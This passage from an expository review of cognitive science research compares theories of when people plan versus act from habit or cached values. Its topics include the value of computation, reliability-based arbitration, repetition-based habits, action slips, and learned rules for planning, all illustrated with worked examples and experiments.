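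These results are good evidence that the brain tracks how accurate its predictions have been, but weaker evidence that this tracking determines whether people plan. In Kim's data, activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex most closely followed the higher of the two systems' reliabilities. That value doesn't indicate which system is more reliable, so the activity could reflect general confidence. An agent that weighed the benefits of planning against the time and effort it takes would also need to know how accurate its stored values were, so it might have reliability signals too.

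### When an uncertain value is not worth checking

In the reliability view, control depends on which of two estimates of an action's value is more reliable. The value of computation depends instead on whether a better estimate could change the choice, and whether the improvement would be worth the computation required. The two theories can therefore make different predictions about an action whose stored value is very uncertain.

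Suppose an agent knows that B is worth 8. Its stored value for A is 20, but A is equally likely to be worth 10 or 30. The stored value is wrong by 10 either way, so its variance is 100. If planning can estimate A's value with a variance of 1, Daw's rule gives control to planning. But the agent should take A whether it is worth 10 or 30, so planning gains nothing. If planning also reduces the agent's reward by 1.5, an agent that follows Daw's rule loses that much every time it faces the choice.

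Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, avoid this waste. In their model, the agent works out an action's value by planning only if

value of perfect information > average reward per second × seconds of planning

The agent calculates the left-hand side from the distributions in the caching system, so it doesn't have to plan to find out whether planning is worthwhile. Roughly, the value of perfect information about an action is high when the action's distribution overlaps with that of the best action or, if the action is the best, with that of the second best. In the example the distributions don't overlap, so the value is zero.

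An experimenter could test the two theories against each other by changing only the value of B. If B is worth 18 instead of 8, the agent gains 8 by switching whenever A turns out to be worth 10. The expected gain from planning is then 4, well above the 1.5 the agent gives up to plan. The uncertainty about A has not changed, so a pure reliability theory predicts as much planning as before, while the value of computation predicts more. The experimenter would need a sign of planning besides choices, such as slower responses, because a planner and a cached agent both take A when B is worth 8.

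Choosing the more reliable system has an advantage when the agent's model of the environment is poor. Keramati and colleagues assume that planning reveals the exact value of an action, but they acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for example when the rewards for two options have just switched. An agent may then do better to trust its cached values even if planning takes no time or effort. This is a limitation of their model more than of the value of computation in general, because an agent can account for likely planning errors when it estimates the gain from planning.

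Reliability alone is less able to explain how the size of rewards affects planning. If all rewards become five times larger, both systems' variances become 25 times larger, so the same system still has the lower variance. Under Daw's rule, higher stakes therefore don't lead to more planning. In the version by Lee and colleagues, larger rewards would increase the reward prediction errors but not the state prediction errors. Unless the model adjusts for the range of rewards, cached values would then count as less reliable and planning would increase, whether or not it could improve the choice. To explain why people might think harder for a larger prize, the theory must also assume that effort can make their plans more accurate and that they weigh this effort against the reward.

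The reliability view can explain some effects of time pressure. A deadline shortens the search and makes planning less accurate, which favors cached values even without a penalty for planning time. But the view doesn't explain why a person with no deadline may also hurry when there are other rewards to collect. Keramati's rule does, because when the average reward is higher, each second of planning forgoes more reward.

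Reliability is also hard to use as an explanation of when agents plan, because in the models by Daw and Lee the agent computes planned values throughout and sometimes ignores them. Relying on cached values therefore doesn't save it any computation. Dolan and Dayan describe an fMRI experiment that offers some support for the idea that the brain computes both kinds of value in parallel. People chose between a well-practiced pair of options and part of a decision tree. Activity in the caudate, a region deep in the brain, followed the planned values, while activity in the nearby putamen followed the cached ones, even for actions the person did not choose. But this choice required both kinds of value, so the result does not show that people also plan when cached values would be enough.

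### Combining reliability with cost

Daw and colleagues described a way to combine the two ideas. An agent could search part of the way along a path, then compare uncertainties to decide whether to search further or use a cached value for the rest. The agent would weigh the time or energy that more search takes against the better choices it might lead to.

Sheikhnezhad Fard and Trappenberg (2019), in *A Novel Model for Arbitration Between Planning and Habitual Control Systems*, used a simpler combination to control a simulated robot arm with two joints. The arm always uses cached control for the first two steps of a reach, because it is faster. It then continues with cached control if the last reward prediction error was smaller than 1, and otherwise switches to planning. The arm learned quickly and coped with changes in its environment. But the preference for speed is a fixed rule that doesn't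 take into account whether planning a particular movement is worth the extra time.

Kim and colleagues tested a combination of reliability and planning effort in people, using task complexity as a stand-in for effort. In their experiment, 24 adults made two choices in a row on each trial to win colored tokens, whose value in cents changed from trial to trial. The second choice had either two or four options. In some blocks, each choice led to its more likely next state 90% of the time, and in others the two possible next states were equally likely.

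Kim and colleagues found that people planned more when there were more options, the opposite of what they had expected. They compared 117 versions of their model, and in the one that fitted best, complexity multiplied α, the rate at which control moves to planning. In the earlier example, doubling α would raise *P* from 26% to 42%. When there were more options and the transitions were also random, people fell back on cached values. Kim and colleagues suggest that people respond to a harder task by planning more, until the gain no longer outweighs the mental effort.

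But the experiment does not isolate that effort. Random transitions also produce large state prediction errors, which make planning less reliable, and they reduce what planning can gain. If both options at the first choice lead to the same two states with equal probability, it makes no difference which one a person picks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that having four options instead of two also affects cached values, because people have fewer chances to try each one. Daw's simulations with the lever and the chain favored planning for the same reason, although the model did not penalize effort.

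## The view that repetition builds habits whatever planning is worth

Daw, Lee and Keramati disagree about when an agent should rely on a habit, but all three model the habit as a cached value that the agent learns from rewards. Miller and colleagues model habits without values. In their account, an action becomes habitual because the agent has often taken it in the same situation, and reward matters only because it gives the agent a reason to take the action. The idea goes back to Thorndike's law of exercise, according to which merely performing an action makes it more likely in future.

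### A habit with no stored value

Each action available in a situation has a habit strength between 0 and 1. When the agent acts, the strength of the action it chose moves toward 1, and the strengths of the alternatives move toward 0:

new strength of chosen action = old strength + learning rate × (1 − old strength)

new strength of other actions = old strength + learning rate × (0 − old strength)

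In the version in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, all strengths start at 0.5. The rule has the same form as the one for cached values, but the agent compares the old strength with what it did instead of what it received.

Suppose the driver from the first section can turn left toward the old house or right, and the learning rate is 0.1. After one left turn, the habit strength is 0.55 for turning left and 0.45 for turning right. After ten left turns the strengths are 0.83 and 0.17, and after twenty they are 0.94 and 0.06. The driver then moves to a house on the right. The strength of the left turn stays at 0.94 because it doesn't depend on the value of the old house. If the driver goes left once more out of habit and finds strangers living there, the strength rises slightly, to 0.945, whereas a cached value would fall. The driver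 would then have to turn right seven times in a row before turning right became the stronger habit, and something other than habit would have to produce the first of those turns.

The size of the reward has no direct effect either. Twenty left turns produce a strength of 0.94 whether arriving home is worth 10 points or 1,000. A larger reward can still strengthen the habit indirectly, by making the driver choose the left turn more consistently. In the long run, an action's habit strength approaches the proportion of the time the agent takes it, so a driver who turns left on 60% of trips ends up with a strength of around 0.6.

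In The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), Amitai Shenhav, one of the theory's proposers, concluded that if habits rest on value, learning an outcome's new value should be enough to change them. Otherwise, the person has to relearn the behavior itself.

A value-free habit system cannot find good actions by itself, so Miller and colleagues pair it with a goal-directed system that learns from reward. The habit system counts every action, whichever system chose it, so it gradually copies what the goal-directed system does. In one simulation, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was. After 1,000 trials, the reward rates swapped. The goal-directed system soon rated B higher, but the habit system kept favoring A long after the swap, until the agent had been choosing B consistently.

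An arbiter in the model sets how much weight the goal-directed and habitual systems get. The goal-directed system gains influence when the available actions lead to clearly different outcomes, and the habitual system gains influence when one action has become much more habitual than the others. The agent never estimates how much it would gain from planning or what resources planning would use.

### Why cached values may not be habits

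Miller's group objects to equating habits with model-free learning, partly because doing so conflicts with what psychologists have traditionally meant by a habit. A model-free agent repeats an action because it expects the action to bring reward. As Nebe and colleagues put it, such learning depends entirely on the value of outcomes, so it does not capture the independence from outcomes that is supposed to define a habit.

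Their other argument comes from neuroscience. Damage to different parts of the striatum and prefrontal cortex can make an animal's behavior either more habitual or more goal-directed, which suggests separate circuits. But signals of planned and cached values tend to appear in largely the same regions, mostly within the goal-directed circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore place planning and cached values in one value-based system, with habits outside it. They acknowledge exceptions, including the experiment in which activity in the caudate followed planned values and activity in the putamen followed cached ones. Overlap in brain scans is also weak evidence that two processes are the same, since one region can contain both.

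Stronger evidence comes from people's mistakes. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalyzed seven datasets covering 594 participants. In each block of the task, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of two to six pictures. Each picture had two wrong keys, so Collins could check whether people who made an error avoided whichever wrong key they had tried more often. A model-free learner should avoid that key, because each failure lowers its value.

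With two or three pictures, people avoided their earlier errors. With six, too many to hold in working memory, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets with six-picture blocks. In two datasets it reversed late in learning, so that people tended to repeat the error they had made more often. Even a model-free learner that ignored failures could not reproduce this pattern, because working memory still helped people avoid some errors and another process had to counteract it. The best-fitting model combined working memory with a slow process that treated "incorrect" feedback exactly like "correct" feedback, and so strengthened the tendency to press whatever key the person had pressed before.

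Collins also showed why researchers could mistake this process for model-free learning. In simulations of a choice between two options, the slow process performed at chance when it worked alone. When working memory guided some of the choices, the agent chose the better option more often. The slow process then repeated those choices, so its preferences resembled learned values. Researchers therefore cannot easily distinguish the slow process from model-free learning in an experiment where people mostly choose the most rewarding option.

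The result does not rule out cached values in other tasks, where Collins notes that value learning might contribute more. She also notes that people tested later, when working memory can no longer help, make choices consistent with value learning. Research on mice also suggests that brains use both value learning and repetition. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports that dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum signals the difference between the movement an animal makes and the one predicted, and that manipulating this signal changes learning. The signal by itself could not support learning from reward, but together with reward prediction errors it helped mice settle into stable responses to sounds.

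### Habits and goals in one decision

Miller's model still needs an arbiter, and the evidence that brains contain one is limited. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024) propose a model without an arbiter in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*. The agent's preference for each action builds up step by step until one preference reaches a threshold. Each preference starts at a level set by habit strength, which grows by the same kind of rule as in Miller's model. At each step, the agent considers a single goal, such as food or leisure, and its preference for each action rises according to how likely that action seems to achieve the goal. The agent considers a goal more often if it is important and seems attainable.

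Zhang and colleagues simulated animals that could rest or press a lever that produced food 60% of the time. After 40 or 240 training trials, they made food worthless to half of the animals and stopped delivering it to all of them. With 40 training trials, the animals for which food was worthless stopped pressing much sooner than the others. With 240, pressing declined almost in parallel in the two groups. When the researchers varied the length of training, the groups' pressing rates became comparable only after about 170 trials.

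A simplified example, in which the threshold is 1 and food has lost its value, shows how long training produces this effect. The agent mostly considers other goals, such as mating, that neither action can achieve. Because it allows that the environment may have changed, it never rules out that pressing might achieve them, and its estimate of the chance settles at about 0.08. It has rarely tried resting, so its estimate for resting stays near its initial guess of 0.5. After long training, pressing might start at 0.95 and reach 1.03 in a single step, so the agent presses. After moderate training, pressing might start at 0.75 and reach only 0.91 after two steps. Resting starts at 0 and reaches 1 in those two steps, so the agent rests.

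The habit therefore needs a push from goals to reach the threshold, even though the goals are unrealistic. This makes the result somewhat fragile. If the agent allows for too little change in its environment, the push is too weak even after long training. If it allows for too much, it ignores devaluation even after moderate training. Zhang's team suggest that people in a laboratory know the rules are unlikely to change, which might explain why researchers have struggled to produce the effect of long training in humans.

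The figure of 170 trials also depends on the learning rate for habits, which the researchers set at 0.04. Miller's group used rates as low as 0.001, at which a habit takes thousands of trials to reach full strength. The simulation shows that insensitivity to devaluation can arise in an agent that never weighs whether planning is worthwhile, but it doesn't predict how much training a real rat needs.

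The model can also explain why rats trained on two levers for two foods remain sensitive to devaluation. Each time the agent presses one lever, the habit of pressing the other weakens, so both habits stay at a strength of around 0.5. Daw and colleagues attribute the same finding to a shortage of data for learning cached values. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a model with an arbiter that blends habits and goals could produce much the same choices as theirs, so response times would be a better test. Their model predicts that even a habitual response becomes slower after devaluation, because the goal that used to speed it up is gone.

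Under either model, the value of computation could still help explain why brains have habits at all. Collins suggests that copying past choices may be a resource-rational way to get good behavior from a simpler learning rule. But an agent that benefits from habits overall could still follow one when brief planning would be well worth the effort.

### Slips as goal-directed actions

The psychologists Jan De Houwer, Agnes Moors and Eike Buabang argue nearly the opposite, that much apparently habitual behavior is goal-directed. On this view, a person chooses the action they expect to bring the best result, but the expectation may be out of date. *The role of goal-directed processes in the causation of seemingly habitual behavior* gives the example of typing an old password. On the repetition view, the login screen directly triggers the old keystrokes, whereas on the goal-directed view, the person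 types them because they briefly expect the old password to work.

A person can slip without having forgotten the change. Köster (2021) proposes in *Are Action Slips Goal-Directed after All?* that slips come from errors in retrieving information about what an action leads to. Suppose one key used to produce a 10-point reward 90% of the time and another key 10% of the time, but the probabilities have since swapped. Someone who retrieves the old probabilities plans with a faulty model, valuing the first key at 9 points and the second at 1, and presses the wrong one.

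Buabang, Koester and colleagues (2021), in *A Goal-Directed Account of Action Slips*, tested the idea by teaching people four combinations of stimulus, response and outcome, over one day or four, and then reversing two of them. People made more slips after the longer training and under time pressure. They also reported the old outcomes for their responses more often, in line with their slips. The goal-directed view predicts this, but the result doesn't establish that the old beliefs caused the slips, because long practice could strengthen both a direct link from stimulus to response and the memory of the response's old outcome.

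Outdated beliefs about what an action produces cannot fully explain why people keep performing it after they stop wanting the outcome. Someone who correctly remembers that a key earns crisps, and knows they no longer want crisps, has no reason to press it. If they press it anyway, explaining this as goal-directed requires assuming that they retrieved the crisps' old value, misread the instructions, or were pursuing another goal, such as relieving boredom. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reject the last of these as a general explanation of habits. They cite direct tests in which habits did not depend on implicit goals, and conclude from their own reanalysis of data on slips that habitual responses become active regardless of goals, though people can also perform them in pursuit of one. The goal-directed view is testable only if researchers measure the proposed belief or goal separately, because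 they could invent one to fit almost any action.

### What the rival views predict

The views make similar predictions about training and time pressure, for different reasons, but differ more about reward. The table gives their predictions for how often an agent keeps to its old behavior after a change in the outcome or in how to obtain it.

| View | Longer training | Larger rewards | Less time to think |
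|---|---|---|---|
| Value of computation | More old behavior, as practice removes doubt about which action is best | Less old behavior if doubt remains, otherwise no change | More, because planning costs more or cannot finish |
| Reliability | More in simple tasks, as cached values become more certain than plans | No change under Daw's rule if all rewards grow in proportion | More, because a shorter search is less accurate |
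| Repetition, with habits and goals in one decision | More, depending on the number of repetitions | No change in habit strength for the same number of repetitions, but a stronger pull from current goals | More, because the habitual action has a head start |
| Goal-directed slips | More, accompanied by outdated beliefs | Less, if people take more care to recall what has changed | More, accompanied by outdated beliefs |

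The prediction about reward in the last row extends the repetition view, which is mainly about where the mistaken information comes from. The prediction depends on when the rewards are large. If they are large only during training, they should make no difference once the number of repetitions is equal. If they are large at the moment of choice, they can make current goals more influential, so people may abandon an old habit without having calculated that planning is worthwhile. A drop in habitual behavior at higher stakes therefore doesn't by itself show that people weigh the benefits of planning against the time and effort it takes.

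## The view that people learn from experience when to plan

A person could act as though they had weighed the benefits of planning against the time and effort it takes, without doing the calculation. They would only need to learn in which situations planning has helped in the past, and plan in situations that look similar. A commuter whose usual road is often closed might learn to check the route before leaving, and keep checking without considering each morning whether it is worth the effort.

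This view offers an answer to both the regress and the intractability objections, because looking up a learned rule takes almost no computation. Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, add that people often have no time to calculate, since someone who needs to suppress an automatic response has to do it before the response occurs. There is also usually something to learn about when planning helps. Simon and Daw (2011), in *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, found in simulations that how well planning performs relative to cached values depends on how noisy and changeable the rewards are.

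This view and the value of computation predict different behavior mainly when the environment changes. An agent that calculates the value of planning afresh adjusts as soon as it believes the payoffs have changed, while an agent with a learned rule keeps applying the rule until experience corrects it. Psychologists call this kind of learning metacognitive reinforcement learning, because the agent uses rewards to learn how to think.

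### Two ways to learn the rule

The simplest version treats planning and cached behavior as two strategies and stores a value for each. After using a strategy, the agent takes the reward, subtracts a penalty for thinking, and moves the strategy's stored value some fraction of the way toward the result. A cached agent uses the same rule to learn the values of actions.

Suppose that road closures are common, so the commuter earns 10 points by planning and loses 2 to the effort, while the familiar route earns 5 on average. Both stored values start at 0 and the learning rate is one half. After one try at each strategy, the value of planning is 4 and the value of the familiar route is 2.5. After many tries they are close to 8 and 5, so the commuter plans. Then the closures end, and the familiar route earns 10 every time. Planning still brings the 8 points the commuter expects, so there is no prediction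 error, and a commuter who never experiments could go on planning forever. To discover the change, the commuter has to set off without planning. One such trip raises the stored value of the familiar route from 5 to 7.5, and a second raises it to 8.75, which is more than the value of planning.

One number per strategy is too crude for someone who has to decide what to think about as well as whether to think. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2022) tested a more detailed version called the learned value of computation. It predicts the value of each planning step from 52 features, such as how uncertain the agent is about a location and whether it has already found a good path. Each feature has a weight, which the agent revises as it sees results. To keep experimenting, the agent draws several sets of weights that are plausible given the evidence so far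 and averages them. It then usually takes the step with the highest predicted value, but occasionally takes one at random.

The other mechanism, policy-gradient learning, stores no values. The agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each choice, and it adjusts the policy directly. In a stripped-down version with a single weight, θ,

probability of planning = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

new θ = old θ + learning rate × net reward × gradient

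Moving θ in the direction of the gradient makes the agent's last choice more probable. If *p* is the probability of planning, the gradient is 1 − *p* after the agent has planned and −*p* after it has not. Suppose the roads are still often closed, the learning rate is 0.1, and θ starts at 0, which makes *p* 50%. If the commuter plans and nets 8 points, θ rises by 0.4 and *p* goes up to 60%. If the commuter takes the familiar route and gets 5 points, θ falls by 0.25 and *p* goes down to 44%. Either choice becomes more likely after the commuter makes it, but the increase is larger for planning, so over many trips the commuter will tend to plan.

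Learning from rewards alone is slow, because they arrive only after the agent has acted and don't show which piece of thinking helped. So He and his co-authors considered whether the brain also rewards itself after each step of planning. This internal reward, or pseudo-reward, is the value of the plan the agent now prefers minus the value of the plan it preferred before the step. Both values take into account what the agent has just found out.

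In the second section's first example, if the agent finds that A is worth only 6, it switches to B, which is worth 8, and gets an internal reward of 2. If it finds that A is worth 14, it stays with A and gets no reward. The average reward is 1, which is also the expected gain from planning in the value of computation. An agent with this signal could learn roughly what this gain is from experience, instead of calculating it.

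### How people adjust their planning

To study this learning, He and colleagues designed an experiment that made planning visible. People guided a spider through a maze and won or lost the points at each location on its path. The points were hidden, but people could click on a location to reveal them before the spider set off. The researchers counted each click as a step of planning and charged for it. They assigned 208 people at random to four conditions, with 35 mazes each, and left out 15 people who never clicked.

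| Possible points at each location | Price of a click | Average clicks per maze | Trend over the 35 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000, −100, −50, 50 or 100 | 5 | 5.58 | Up |
| −1,000, −100, −50, 50 or 100 | 1 | 5.69 | Up |
| −6, −4, −2, 2, 4 or 6 | 5 | 0.64 | Down |
| −6, −4, −2, 2, 4 or 6 | 1 | 2.59 | Down |

The number of points deducted per click made a difference only when the rewards were small. With large rewards, one click could improve the expected score by up to 160 points, so it hardly mattered whether the deduction was 5 points or 1. With small rewards, one click could improve the expected score by at most 2 points, which could justify a deduction of 1 point but never 5. People who faced small rewards and the 5-point deduction came close to the best policy, which was not to click at all. This group may have done even better than it appeared, because people who never clicked were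 left out.

People clearly adapted, but it is harder to tell how. Their instructions were minimal, so someone who calculated the value of every click afresh might also have clicked more as they found out how large the rewards were. He's team fitted eight models to the number of clicks, and policy-gradient models best explained the behavior of 137 of the 193 people. The evidence for internal rewards is weaker. The best single model included them, but it described only an estimated 25% of people, and as a group the models with internal rewards did no better than those without. All eight were models of learning, so the comparison favors one way of learning over another but does not show whether people learned a rule at all or worked out the value of clicking as they went along.

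Some people adapted badly when rewards were small and clicks cost little, clicking more over time instead of less. Their average learning rate was 0.025, compared with 0.006 for those who adapted best. The people who adapted badly may have overreacted to each result and swung between too much planning and too little, although the other conditions showed no such difference in learning rates. People can learn how to plan as well as how much. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which people gradually came to use the planning strategy that suited each environment.

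### A rule that outlasts its environment

If people learn a rule for when to plan, it should affect their behavior for a while after the environment changes. Held, Lesage and colleagues looked for this effect in *When models matter* (2025), using the two-step task with the spaceships and planets. They varied how often the pair of ships changed from one trial to the next. Planning is more useful when the pair changes often, because only a planner can carry over what it has just learned to a different pair. When the same pair keeps coming back, repeating the last rewarded choice works nearly as well.

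The researchers analyzed data from 140 psychology students. For the first 125 trials, the pair changed 80% of the time for one group and 20% of the time for the other. For the second 125 trials, it changed half the time for everybody. Nobody told the students these frequencies. In the second 125 trials, the average model-based weight was 0.79 in the group that had seen frequent changes and 0.67 in the group that had seen few. The difference of 0.4 standard deviations was fairly small, but significant in a one-sided test.

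Both groups faced the same task in the second phase, so the difference presumably came from their experience in the first. But they may not have learned a rule about when to plan. The group with frequent changes had more practice at applying new information about a planet to a different pair of ships, which may have made planning easier. The other group had more opportunity to build habits by repetition, and in the second phase they were more inclined to pick the same ship again regardless of reward. Miller's theory could explain this tendency without any learning about strategies.

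The finding also depends on the fitted model. If one group relied more on planning, a change of pair should have made less difference to how strongly a good or bad outcome influenced their next choice. Held and colleagues predicted this pattern in the raw choices but did not find it.

The students also had little evidence to learn from. The researchers simulated 500 agents in each of the two training environments. The correlation between an agent's model-based weight and its points was 0.17 when the pair changed often, and 0.04, no different from chance, when it seldom did. Planning may have helped an individual more than these correlations suggest, because the agents differed in other ways that affected their scores. Still, with correlations this weak, practice and repetition are at least as plausible an explanation as a learned preference for planning.

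### Exerting control where it does not pay

Metacontrol misgeneralization means applying a learned rule for when to plan in an environment where the rule no longer works well. Research on a related decision, when to exert cognitive control, provides more direct evidence that people make this sort of mistake. Cognitive control means overriding an automatic response in favor of one that fits the current goal. In the Stroop task, the standard example, people see the name of a color printed in a different color, such as the word RED in blue. Reading the word is close to automatic, while naming the color takes effort.

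According to the learned value of control model, which Lieder and colleagues developed, people predict how much control is worth from the features of the situation. In its simplest form,

learned value of control = sum of the weights of the features present − cost of control

People learn the weights from experience. When control brings more reward than the person predicted, the weights of the features present go up, and when it brings less, they go down.

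Because the weights belong to features, what a person learns in one situation carries over to others with the same features, which is usually useful. Lieder's group simulated an experiment by Bugg, Jacoby and Chanani in which people named the animals in pictures with an animal's name printed on top. For some species the printed name was usually wrong, so people had to ignore it. When people later saw new pictures with wrong names, they named the animals faster if they belonged to these species than if they belonged to species whose printed names had usually been right. The model reproduced this result and those of four other experiments, and fitted better than simpler rules such as repeating whatever worked last time. In four of the five cases, though, the researchers had set some of the model's parameters to fit the results they were explaining.

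Adding up weights leads to mistakes when the best response to a combination of features differs from the best response to each feature alone. Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment to elicit such mistakes in *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*. On each trial, people could name the color or read the word, but only one of these earned points, and they had to learn which. In the training phase, a single feature determined the answer. For example, naming the color might earn points when the color was blue or when the word was RED, but the two never appeared together. In the next phase they did, and reading the word earned points instead. People who added up the learned weights would name the color, which took more effort and earned nothing.

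People did tend to make this mistake. They named the color more often for these stimuli than for control stimuli where reading was also rewarded but neither feature had favored either response. People usually prefer the easier task, which here was reading, so tiredness or boredom should have led to fewer of these mistakes, not more.

The researchers also varied how often people saw stimuli with only one of the two features, for which naming the color was still rewarded. These stimuli made up 0%, 20% or 50% of the second phase. The more of them people saw, the more often they wrongly named the color when both features were present. To see why this would happen, suppose blue and RED each have a weight of 10 points. Together they predict 20 points for naming the color, but the person gets 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight falls by 2, to 8. Then blue appears with a word that has a weight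 of 0, and naming the color earns 10 points. That is 2 more than predicted, so the weight of blue rises to 8.2. Each such stimulus undoes part of the correction. A learner that only adds up weights for single features can therefore never get all the stimuli right. To do so, it would have to store something about the combination.

The model did not predict one result. People who saw more of the single-feature stimuli also named the color too often for the control stimuli, which shared no color or word with them. A higher overall payoff for effort cannot explain this, because naming the color paid on 50% of trials in every group. Bustamante and colleagues could reproduce the result by letting the model learn a general value of control faster than the values of particular features, but they made this change after seeing the data. The rules may have been harder to learn in some groups than in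 others, but that would not explain the extra mistakes that the same people made when blue and RED appeared together.

The experiment had only 30 participants, ten in each group, and the researchers recommend repeating it with more. It also concerns a choice between two quick responses, neither of which involves working out consequences from a model. The experiment therefore makes misgeneralization in planning more plausible but does not demonstrate it.

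Learned control does not always carry over, even between similar stimuli. In *Selective reinforcement of conflict processing in the Stroop task*, Prével, Krebs and colleagues (2021) tested whether people would change how they dealt with conflict if rewards depended on whether the word and the color conflicted. In two experiments, the rewards affected the size of the Stroop effect, the usual slowing when word and color conflict, but only in the first half of each block. In a third, the rewards affected it overall, but the researchers found no evidence of this on separate test items. People may have learned about the particular stimuli that earned rewards instead of a rule about conflict. With the pictures of animals, learning did carry over, perhaps because a species is an obvious category to attach a rule to.

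### When a learned rule becomes an error

Carrying a rule into a new environment is not irrational in itself. The first time someone sees RED in blue, naming the color is a sensible but wrong guess, because it has always been worthwhile when either feature appeared and they have no reason to think the combination is special. Whether continuing to name the color is an error depends on how much evidence against the rule the person has had, and on whether they could reasonably have been expected to notice it.

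People in Bustamante's experiment had strong evidence, because the feedback was perfectly consistent and each person had 40 trials in all with combinations like RED in blue. Mistakes became less frequent over those trials but did not go away. Someone who had considered that a combination might have its own rule could have learned the rule after seeing the combination only a few times. But several such combinations were mixed in with many other stimuli, and in two of the three groups the old rule still worked for the other stimuli that shared a feature with them. Limited memory, or a reasonable reluctance to look for exceptions, may therefore partly explain why the mistakes persisted.

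The same standard applies to the students in the spaceship task. Suppose a student enters the second phase 95% sure that the pair of ships still stays the same on 80% of trials, and the only alternative they consider is 50%. By Bayes' rule, it would take about 13 trials on average for the evidence to make the alternative as likely as the old rate. The second phase lasted 125 trials. If the difference between the groups persisted throughout, people were much slower than this ideal learner. But Held's team fitted a single weight to the whole phase, so the difference could also have been large at first and then disappeared. They did not test whether people unlearn what they have learned. They expect unlearning to be slow, because in their laboratory's other experiments such settings took a long time to learn and seemed hard to undo.

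People can adapt faster when the old rule visibly stops working. Lieder and colleagues also simulated a visual search experiment by Lin, Lu and He, in which people looked for a letter that was always inside a green circle. Later the letter was equally likely to be in any of four colored circles. At first people were slower to find it in a circle of another color, but they soon began to lose this bias. The original model could not reproduce both this rapid unlearning and the slow improvement during training, so Lieder and colleagues suggest adding a mechanism that speeds up learning when the environment seems to have changed.

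Searching the wrong circle wastes time on every trial, so the searcher finds out at once that the rule has failed. People often get no such sign when they plan too much or too little. The commuter who still plans after the roadworks have ended arrives on time every day, and a student who plans too little in the spaceship task still collects treasure. People may therefore keep a rule for when to plan longer than a rule for where to look, even if they learn both equally fast.

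Telling people about the change would be a stronger test of whether they follow a learned rule. In the studies by Held's and Bustamante's groups, participants could learn of the change only from experience. Someone who calculates the value of planning afresh should change their behavior as soon as they are told and believe it. If people keep planning as before, even though they correctly report the new payoffs and what planning would now gain them, a mistaken belief about the environment cannot explain their behavior.

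## Whether human thinking follows the value of computation

People who follow learned rules may still plan about as much as they would if they used the value of computation to decide. People's choices don't show how much they planned or what they planned about, so testing this requires a separate record of their planning. In one maze experiment, people could take only eight routes, but before choosing one they could look up the rewards along them in more than 2.7 billion different orders.

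### Planning one click at a time

In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues made the search visible with the kind of maze that He and colleagues later used. In their first experiment, 51 people each planned 30 routes of three moves. Every location was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points with equal probability, and participants lost 1 point each time they clicked to reveal a value.

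To derive the best clicking strategy, the researchers treated each maze as a meta-level decision problem, in which a state is the set of rewards the person has seen so far. They worked backward from the states in which every reward is visible. The only option there is to stop, which is worth the total of the best route. One click earlier, clicking is worth the average value of the states it could lead to, minus 1 point. The value of the state is the higher of the values of clicking and stopping. Repeating this calculation back to the maze before any clicks gives the best action in every state.

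Before the first click, for example, every route has an expected total of 0. If the click reveals 5 or 10 points, the person can take that route, and if it reveals a loss, they can take another. The click therefore raises the expected total by (5 + 10)/4, or 3.75 points, which is well above the points deducted for it.

People scored 6.54 points per maze, about 70% of the optimal strategy's 9.33. They almost always took the best route given what they had seen, so the shortfall came from their planning. About 45% of their planning decisions were not the best available, but many of these were nearly as good. Overall, people achieved 86.8% of the highest possible value of computation. Most of the mistakes were clicks in the wrong place. Among the rest, people stopped too early more than four times as often as they stopped too late.

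The optimal strategy still predicted people's clicks better than standard search methods did. But on a scale where random clicking scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, it scored only 0.115, compared with 0.083 for the next best method. Some unpredictability was unavoidable because the mazes were symmetrical and many clicks were equally good.

### Search methods that suit different mazes

In 2022, the same team published four larger experiments with 777 people in total. They compared the optimal strategy with three classic search methods. Breadth-first search looks at every location one move away before any that are two moves away. Depth-first search follows one route to its end before starting another. Best-first search continues along whichever route has the highest expected total so far. The researchers combined each method with rules that limit the search, such as stopping once a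 route is good enough or ignoring a route after a large loss, to produce 48 models.

In the first of these experiments, the 95 participants had to wait three seconds for each click instead of losing points. They could click only on locations next to the start or to one they had already revealed. The myopic policy, which looks only one computation ahead, did poorly because reaching a location that might change the choice can take two clicks.

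People did much better than random clicking and earned only 0.92 points less than the best possible average for the number of clicks they made. They clicked on a route with the highest expected total 81.5% of the time, as best-first search and the optimal strategy would usually do. The researchers fitted each model to part of a person's data and tested it on the rest, scoring it by log-likelihood. A lead of 1 means that a model makes the observed clicks about 2.7 times as probable. Over everyone's clicks, the optimal strategy led best-first search by more than 1,250. The result was closer when counted by person. The optimal strategy fitted 45 people best, a version of best-first search fitted 41 best, and other models fitted 9 best.

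The second experiment, with 298 people, varied where large gains and losses could occur, so that a different classic method was close to optimal in each environment.

| Where large gains and losses could occur | Classic method closest to optimal | Model that predicted people best | Its lead in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First location on each route | Breadth-first | Optimal strategy | 1,276 |
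| Any location | Best-first | Best-first, stopping when one route is far enough ahead | 2,150 |
| Last location on each route | Depth-first | Optimal strategy | 606 |

People adapted their search to the environment, which no single classic search method can explain. In the third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere. When the largest rewards were at the ends of routes, they looked there first and planned backward.

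In the third experiment, people also consistently departed from the optimal strategy. When all locations had the same range of rewards, they mostly revealed locations in the order in which they would travel. They had already revealed the preceding location in 92.4% of their clicks, compared with 75.5% for the optimal strategy. This habit lowered their performance only slightly. In the fourth experiment, 93 people planned road trips and looked up hotel prices by typing the names of cities. They showed the same preference for forward search, but broke the forward order more often when doing so was more valuable.

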